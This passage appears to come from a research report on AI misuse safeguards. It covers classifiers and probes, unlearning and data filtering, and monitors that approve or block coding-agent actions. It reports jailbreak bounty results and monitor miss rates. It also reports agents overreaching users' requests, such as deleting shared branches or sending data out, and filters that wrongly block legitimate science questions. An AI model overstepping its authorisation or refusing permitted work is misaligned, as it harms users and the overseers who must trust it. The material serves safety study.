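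Across 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The figure applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. With broader rules that also covered other weapons, the improved classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

People spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, not either of these systems. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and would have been useless as a product. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that makes the model answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions in detail. About 183 active participants spent at least 3,000 hours in total, and none got answers to all ten questions. A public demonstration followed in February 2025, with eight questions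 and a prize of $20,000. Over a week, 339 serious participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak.

A safeguard that sometimes fails can still do a lot of good if an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a person with full instructions completes each step of a project 95% of the time, and a person with half the detail 50% of the time. Their best tester got full detail on six of the prototype's ten questions, so they suppose that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

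0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

A ten-step project has about a 60% chance of success without the classifiers (0.95¹⁰) and about a 7% chance with them (0.77¹⁰). These figures hold only if the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try. Real attackers can ask again and correct their mistakes, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but screening took 50% more compute than before.

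The researchers then tried putting a smaller classifier in front, so that the better one had to check only about 10% of exchanges. The smaller classifier cost a third as much to run per exchange, but it checked every exchange, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost. To make screening very cheap, they needed a first stage that cost almost nothing.

They found one in the main model itself. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each token, called activations, which it uses to work out what comes next. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

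probability of harm = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, which takes far more computation than the probe itself. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe of every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

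The researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one suspicious word would not be enough to stop an answer. They also adjusted the training so that a harmless opening did not count as harmful just because something dangerous came later.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier, a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

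An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a formula for the cost of such an arrangement:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the main model's computation and the stronger classifier would add 25% if it checked everything. With f at 5.5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. (The 0.1% and 25% are the study's illustrative values, because Anthropic keeps the real ones secret.)

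Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the actual figure at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models. The same classifier would be a larger share of a smaller model's cost. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold saving over their own exchange classifier, but the saving over the 2025 design is about 29-fold.

Testers attacked the finished system for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. Testers of the 2025 design found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate they would have found about 3.7 in the new system. If the new system were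 no better, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, so the test supports a real improvement but doesn't prove it. Specialists outside the prize scheme did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version that had no probe, but this took a lot of effort.

### What the error rates mean for a million harmless requests

Anthropic's new system flagged 0.05% of all requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, about a third less than the 0.073% that the 2025 design refused on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call the new system's test a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system runs on real traffic without acting on its decisions. Anthropic says the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% less than the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a small sample of conversations, which isn't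 comparable with a share of all requests. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the new system, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe saved money and may have strengthened the protection, but it did not reduce refusals.

If each rate held for harmless requests in general, a million of them would lead to the following numbers of blocks.

| System | Rate on Claude traffic | Blocks per million harmless requests |
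|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype that people attacked | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved 2025 classifiers, broad weapons rules | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points extra | 3,800 |
| 2025 design in the later comparison | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | 500 |

With the 2026 system, about 55,000 of the million requests would also get a second check, and nearly all of them would pass it. The figure of 500 mistaken flags is slightly too high if some of the flagged requests were dangerous, but probably not by much. If 10 requests in every million were dangerous and the system caught them all, 490 of its 500 flags would still be mistakes, because harmless requests so greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

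Those people are more likely than other users to be asking about science. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 real chemistry questions from a public collection of chats. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues give no such breakdown for the 2026 system, but they report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A chemist might therefore be blocked every week, even if the overall rate is 0.05% and most customers would never notice it.

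### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable work at another developer, Google, on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is harder to screen because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both sound like ordinary programmers. The probes check only what the user sends, not the model's answer. Google has since put probes based on this research into Gemini.

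Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plain requests for attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
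| Requests disguised with known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests rewritten by an AI to avoid detection, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe matched the language model on plain requests and missed fewer requests disguised with known jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many that an AI had rewritten. Overall error was lower when the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash than when either worked alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic had arrived at much the same arrangement, with 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage.

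A rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 wrongly flagged requests in a million, 14 times Anthropic's 500. This doesn't show that Google's filter is worse, because the tests differed. The 0.7% is for a probe on its own, tested on programming requests, which are the easiest to confuse with hacking. Anthropic's rate is for a complete two-stage system that screens all kinds of traffic for requests about weapons few people ask about.

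The study also shows how much a company cares about not annoying its users. When setting the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on unrelated traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, and 25 times as serious as a false alarm on a cybersecurity question. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, so even a small rate of false alarms affects far more people.

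### Effects on ability, the product and training

Like a separate classifier, a probe doesn't affect the model's abilities, because it reads activations the model would have produced anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that training the main model to detect misuse itself could damage its other abilities and would make mistakes harder to fix. Filtering does, however, limit what users can get from the model. If a filter blocks a quarter of difficult chemistry questions, a chemist has a less capable assistant even though the model's own abilities are unchanged.

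Filters make the product slightly worse for most customers, who pay for computation that doesn't benefit them and occasionally get a refusal. If a company replaced the 2025 system with the 2026 one, and both cost figures applied to its model, the cost of serving a request would fall from 123.7% to 101% of the cost without a filter, a saving of 18%. The company could spend that money on building better models, but it would still pay about 1% more per request than if it had no filter.

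Cheap screening could also have commercial uses unrelated to weapons. Anthropic says its method can be adapted to any topic, so a company could write rules against spam, or against a shop's chatbot insulting customers or recommending a competitor. Few companies would pay an extra 24% to check every exchange for such things, but many might pay 1%. The gain would probably be modest, because filters for unwanted content, probes, and the practice of putting a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one all existed long before this research. Keeping a chatbot to the shop's rules also makes it more dependable without making it more intelligent.

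Stopping other companies from copying a model is worth much more. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic responded partly by building several classifiers to recognise such traffic. These need data from thousands of requests and hundreds of accounts, because each request may look ordinary and only the pattern across them reveals the copying. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Fable 5, adding filters that limit help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison report that Anthropic made these filters visible to users after complaints.

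Filters against copying slow down companies that would have copied the model, but they also protect the developer's income, which can fund a stronger model. Nobody has measured which effect on AI progress is larger. The filters benefit the developer by preserving its advantage over competitors, whereas RLHF made the model itself more useful to everyone who used it.

The training effect also looks small. A misuse classifier labels exchanges as dangerous or safe, so a model trained on those labels would get better at avoiding dangerous subjects but would not learn whether a proof is correct or a program works. In the distillation case, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against detailed criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Such grades can teach a model to reason better because they measure the quality of the work.

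The published experiments use the verdicts to block exchanges and to improve the filters. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe partly on the scores of a larger classifier. They suggest that future systems might feed the classifier's signals directly into how the model writes its answers, which would end the separation that now keeps the ability effect at zero. If the same technique could reliably detect when a model was about to make a factual mistake, developers would have good reason to train the model on the probe's verdicts, and that could make the model more capable. Developers have no comparable reason to train on the verdicts of a probe for weapons questions, so such a probe could speed up AI mainly through the permission effect.

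## Unlearning and filtering of training data

A misuse classifier is meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning removes the knowledge from a trained model, while data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before the model learns it. A developer can apply unlearning to a finished model and go back to the original if the result is poor. With filtering, the developer has to decide before training starts, and correcting a mistake means training again.

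Unlearning and data filtering both deliberately reduce a model's abilities, so neither is likely to speed up AI as RLHF did. It is hard to limit the loss of ability to the hazardous subject.

### How RMU removes a subject from a trained model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so specialists wrote questions about neighbouring topics, such as research that an attacker would need to understand first. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the method, which suggests that the public questions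 are a fair substitute for the sensitive ones.

The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations and has two aims: to spoil the activations on hazardous text and to keep them as they were on everything else. Li and colleagues pick one layer of the model and a random direction u, which stays fixed. They then adjust the model to make the following total as small as possible:

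L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over tokens t in hazardous texts of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t in ordinary texts of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Here h_old(t) and h_new(t) are the activations of the original and altered models at token t, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The first part is small when every hazardous token produces nearly the same large, meaningless activations, c·u, which later layers cannot use. The second part is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The number c sets the size of the meaningless activations, and α sets the weight given to preserving the rest of the model. The method needs to change only three of the model's layers.

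The hazardous texts were biology papers and material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For the ordinary texts, Li and colleagues first collected harmless writing on biology and computing, but this tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. The method worked better with text on quite different subjects, so they used Wikipedia articles.

RMU was tested on three open models. Random guessing would score 25% on both WMDP and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

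| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The models lost 82–89% of their advantage over guessing in biology and 79–84% in cybersecurity, while their general knowledge scores fell by one or two points. These results compare the same model with and without the safeguard, so they show the safeguard's effect, which the correlations between hazardous knowledge and general ability could not show.

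The loss on MMLU is small partly because the score averages results across 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a 30-point fall in each of two would lower the overall score by only about one point. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply reduced them in virology and computer security, including on introductory material. The ordinary texts used in training covered neither of those two subjects, so the training did not distinguish the parts of virology to keep from the parts to remove.

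Later researchers have tried to make the removal more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge share many internal features, and proposes disturbing only selected features. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

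### Never teaching the model in the first place

The fullest public test of data filtering is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons.

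The filter had to search hundreds of millions of documents with little computation, so it worked in two stages. A language model first compiled a list of suspicious terms from the 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP. A text search for these terms then cleared about 92% of documents, which contained fewer than two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could screen the remaining 8% for documents to discard. This stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

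O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter removed every document the search had caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier and removed only 4.96% of documents, because the classifier labelled nearly half of those caught as harmless. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so a filtered model did not perform worse simply because it had less training text.

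O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. They beat chance in the multiple-choice format but still did worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

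Picking the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology, yet the models treated with RMU scored only 31–34%. RMU probably does more than delete facts, and seems to leave a model unable to answer questions on the subject sensibly. A filtered model doesn't have this problem, as O'Brien and colleagues found that it could answer questions about dangerous biology when they gave it a passage containing the answer.

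They also tried training the models on false information about biological weapons, hoping this would work better than leaving the subject out. It brought no clear improvement, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published a similar experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness, discarded those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data had been filtered.

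The researchers compared six kinds of classifier, from a search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Claude did best on documents they had generated for the purpose, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute. A much smaller model, trained in the same way as Anthropic's misuse classifiers, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to use. When the researchers had Claude double-check the small model's choices, the language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ from the generated ones on which Claude scored well. Even when a classifier scores well, judging the filter therefore requires training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows.

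With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the margin over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The model gave about three fewer correct answers per hundred and kept two-thirds of the little it had known. Scores in general knowledge, prose and programming did not fall significantly, though results in mathematics were noisier. A stricter threshold would have removed more of the hazardous knowledge, but the model's grasp of ordinary chemistry and biology would have been the first to decline.

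Chen and colleagues give no figure for the added computation, but it can be small. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. A classifier with one-hundredth as many parameters as the main model would therefore add about a third of a percent to the training computation if it processed every document once. This computation is needed only once, whereas a misuse classifier adds computation to every request for as long as the model is in use.

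### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

These experiments used small or medium-sized models and tested factual knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison that used a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and tested a practical skill. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task.

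Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security material mixed in with general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software.

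*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material left in and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore prevented 9.5 points of a 57.2-point increase, or about 17%. This may understate the effect, because scores have little room to rise near 100%. On a log-odds scale, which allows for that, the removal prevented about 27% of the increase, so most of the improvement remained by either measure.

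One explanation is that hacking depends largely on general programming ability. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess what might go wrong, test the guess and correct its mistakes, all of which it can practise on ordinary programming tasks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as details of a virus. They contrast these with general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which filtering has not reliably prevented. Hacking requires some precise facts, but apparently also abilities that a model can learn from almost any programming data.

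Two other explanations are possible. The filter may have missed much of the relevant material. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so Moonshot was cutting material only from later training, and the model could still draw on what K3 had already learned. More practice at long tasks may have helped it use that knowledge. A fairer test of never teaching the skill would train a model from scratch, which would be very expensive for one with nearly three trillion parameters.

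Kimi K3 is evidence that hacking skill can be partly separated from programming skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an evaluation by British and American government institutes in which K3, though a strong model in general, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. The article suggests this may be because of how Moonshot trained K3 on other models' answers. But such a gap can close quickly. K3's score on Moonshot's test more than doubled with further training, even without the security material.

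It is less clear how much the removal reduced general programming ability. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so a model can evidently be excellent at programming without this material. Moonshot reported hacking results for the version without the cuts, but it would also have to report that version's Terminal-Bench score to show how much better the model would have been at programming with the material.

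### How well the removal lasts

The effects of unlearning have often failed to last. Li and colleagues' first tests suggested that RMU had made the knowledge unrecoverable, but *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* found that a substantial part could be recovered after RMU and some other methods, though it confirmed no recovery for two of the methods it tested. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that changes made after training are seldom deep enough to remove what a model has learned. A low test score immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

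Filtering lasts much longer than safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with the best of those safeguards. Companies also often retrain models for harmless purposes, to adapt them. This quickly weakened the other safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered information afterwards.

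The researchers caution that the amount of retraining they tested was not large in absolute terms, and that none of their safeguards, even in combination, withstood every attempt. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material, since WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they contain nothing very dangerous. Chen and colleagues left the durability of Anthropic's filtering to later work. Durability hardly matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model already solves 81% of the tasks and an attacker who recovered everything Moonshot had removed would raise that score by less than ten points.

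Nobody has shown how well filtering works as models grow. A more capable model might infer missing facts from related ones, and a model with a search tool can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could have done that search without the model's help.

### What biologists and security workers lose

A misuse classifier that makes a mistake blocks a single request, and the company can exempt customers who have good reason to ask. Removing knowledge from a model affects everyone who uses it, and they may not notice. For example, a virologist who gets a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal may not know to look elsewhere.

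This loss tends not to show in the published averages. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their main test of general knowledge because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That is a sensible way to find out whether filtering damages unrelated subjects, but it cannot show how much a virologist loses. WMDP's biology questions also cover viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but think the general public has little need for such information.

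The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning may harm both equally. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot argued, when it released the model, that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If so, the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed were also a loss to those organisations.

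A company that keeps its model on its own servers can avoid much of the loss. Li and colleagues propose giving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. If the training data was filtered, an unfiltered version of the model may not exist, but the company could let approved users connect the filtered model to a database of the missing material. This would work because filtered models can still use information they are given, though attackers can exploit the same ability. Both arrangements require the company to check who its users are and maintain a second service.

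The product's value barely changes for most other customers. Their requests need no extra computation and trigger no additional false positives. Few people choose an assistant for its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so the loss of usefulness falls almost entirely on a small number of specialists.

### Whether privacy and copyright pay for it

Li and colleagues trace unlearning to privacy laws in Europe and California, which can give people a right to have their data deleted. A company can hardly retrain its model every time someone asks it to delete their personal details. Copyright holders also want companies to remove their work from models. These demands give companies a commercial reason to fund unlearning research, and if the same methods removed hazardous knowledge, safety researchers could use them at little extra cost.

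Unlearning a specific text differs from unlearning a dangerous subject. Somebody who asks for the deletion of a medical record or a novel can point to the exact text, and success means that the model no longer reproduces it. But nobody can list every fact that might help to make a pathogen, so the developer has only a sample of relevant documents and needs the model to lose the whole subject, including facts that aren't in the sample. Li and colleagues therefore didn't use any of WMDP's questions in the unlearning itself.

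They also tested three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr 7B, which did not carry over well to hazardous subjects. One reduced the biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but lowered the general knowledge score by more than 13 points and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00. Another removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in biology but reduced the conversation score to 1.43.

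Customers with privacy or copyright concerns probably pay for some of the groundwork, such as methods for changing one part of a model while preserving the rest. But a customer who wants a name deleted has no reason to pay extra to remove virology knowledge, or to insist on protection against a determined attacker.

Ordinary commercial work contributes more to filtering. Chen and colleagues note that developers and researchers have already altered training data to reduce abusive language, protect private information and make training more efficient. A developer with a system for scoring documents can add a score for weapons at little expense. Better scoring tools could also speed up AI slightly by helping developers choose text that makes models more capable, but developers would build such tools anyway. More specifically, a classifier that can find hacking material could help a developer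 collect more of it. Neither effect resembles RLHF's, because the hazard filter itself only removes material.

### Why open-weight models need these methods most

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a misuse classifier, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. EleutherAI's blog post on the filtering research, *Deep Ignorance*, points out that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only when users must use an interface the developer monitors. Someone running their own copy can leave out any separate filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't recall the copies or correct a mistake later.

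Open-weight models often lack refusals from the start. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it. With open-weight models, the only safeguard a developer can be sure every copy will have is the absence of the dangerous ability. Unlearning can often be reversed, so filtering the training data is the better choice for these models, at least where the danger depends on specialised facts.

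One developer's restraint has limited value if others release models with the same ability. Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5% without the cuts, but scored 81% with them. The cuts therefore kept Moonshot from adding to what attackers could already download, but didn't reduce it. In biology, too, a filtered model protects the public only if no equally capable unfiltered one is available.

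Few open-weight developers seem to be filtering their training data. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he has seen little about it from them. Several leading companies have mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Moonshot's comparison is more informative, though it shows a modest effect. Other developers could publish the same two scores and a third for ordinary programming or biology, which would show how much ability in those subjects the model had lost through filtering.

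## Monitors that approve or block an AI agent's actions

Misuse classifiers and data filtering mainly protect the public from a model's users. People who let an AI agent work on their computers also need protection from the agent, which may delete the wrong files or publish something private. Coding agents have usually asked the user's permission before each risky step. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began using a monitor to approve or block the agent's actions in the user's place.

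Anthropic's version, auto mode, is part of its coding agent Claude Code. It saves customers time, which gives them a reason to want it that they don't have for a filter on weapons questions. That makes companies more likely to adopt auto mode, but also makes it more like RLHF than any of the safeguards discussed so far.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Users could avoid the requests by turning off permission checks or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up. Independent evidence also suggests that asking the user works badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that users' review of the agent's actions was part of the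 problem in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what the command would do. Checking the finished code can't replace reviewing the agent's actions, because the effects of those actions may never appear in the code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a check, since programmers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Claude Code also suspends the user's broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they could let the most damaging commands bypass the monitor.

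The monitor's first stage is a fast filter. In the March version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the session record and answered with a single token, "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answered "allow", the agent went ahead. If it answered "block", the same model reread the record and reasoned about it before making a final decision. Only flagged actions need this slower check, and the second reading adds little computation because the system can reuse most of the work from the first. Anthropic's two-stage misuse classifiers reduce computing costs in much the same way.

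The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain a prompt injection (text someone planted to take control of an agent). A separate probe scans for such text and warns the agent.

The monitor mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent would then receive the reason for the block and look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks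 in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the monitor on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
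| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut false positives from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also let more dangerous actions through. A false positive does the user little harm, since the agent usually finds another way, but a dangerous action that the check misses may be impossible to undo.

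The 17% is nine actions out of 52, a sample small enough that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

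Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully approving every action. In August the company published evidence that few people review actions that carefully.

### People compared with the monitor

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

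Human testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that the monitor missed, while the monitor caught 800 that the testers missed. Having these testers review everything the monitor allowed would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests.

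Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had no stake in the code, so they lost nothing by clicking without reading. The announcement also doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers and the monitor each blocked, which matters because a monitor can always catch more harmful commands by blocking more commands overall. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large difference between the testers and the monitor, and habitual clicking is common outside the study too. By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work.

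People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying access to an airport lounge. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

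Yan's participants had a short list of actions with plain descriptions and nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in the middle of other work. The 13.6% therefore measures how people behave when requests interrupt them all day, and they can do several times as well under better conditions. If the model's objections in Yan's experiment had been final, they would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Auto mode gives the monitor more power to make final decisions than a system that only asks the user again does.

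Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode partly according to the danger. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every command himself when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if auto mode prevents none.

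### OpenAI's Auto-review

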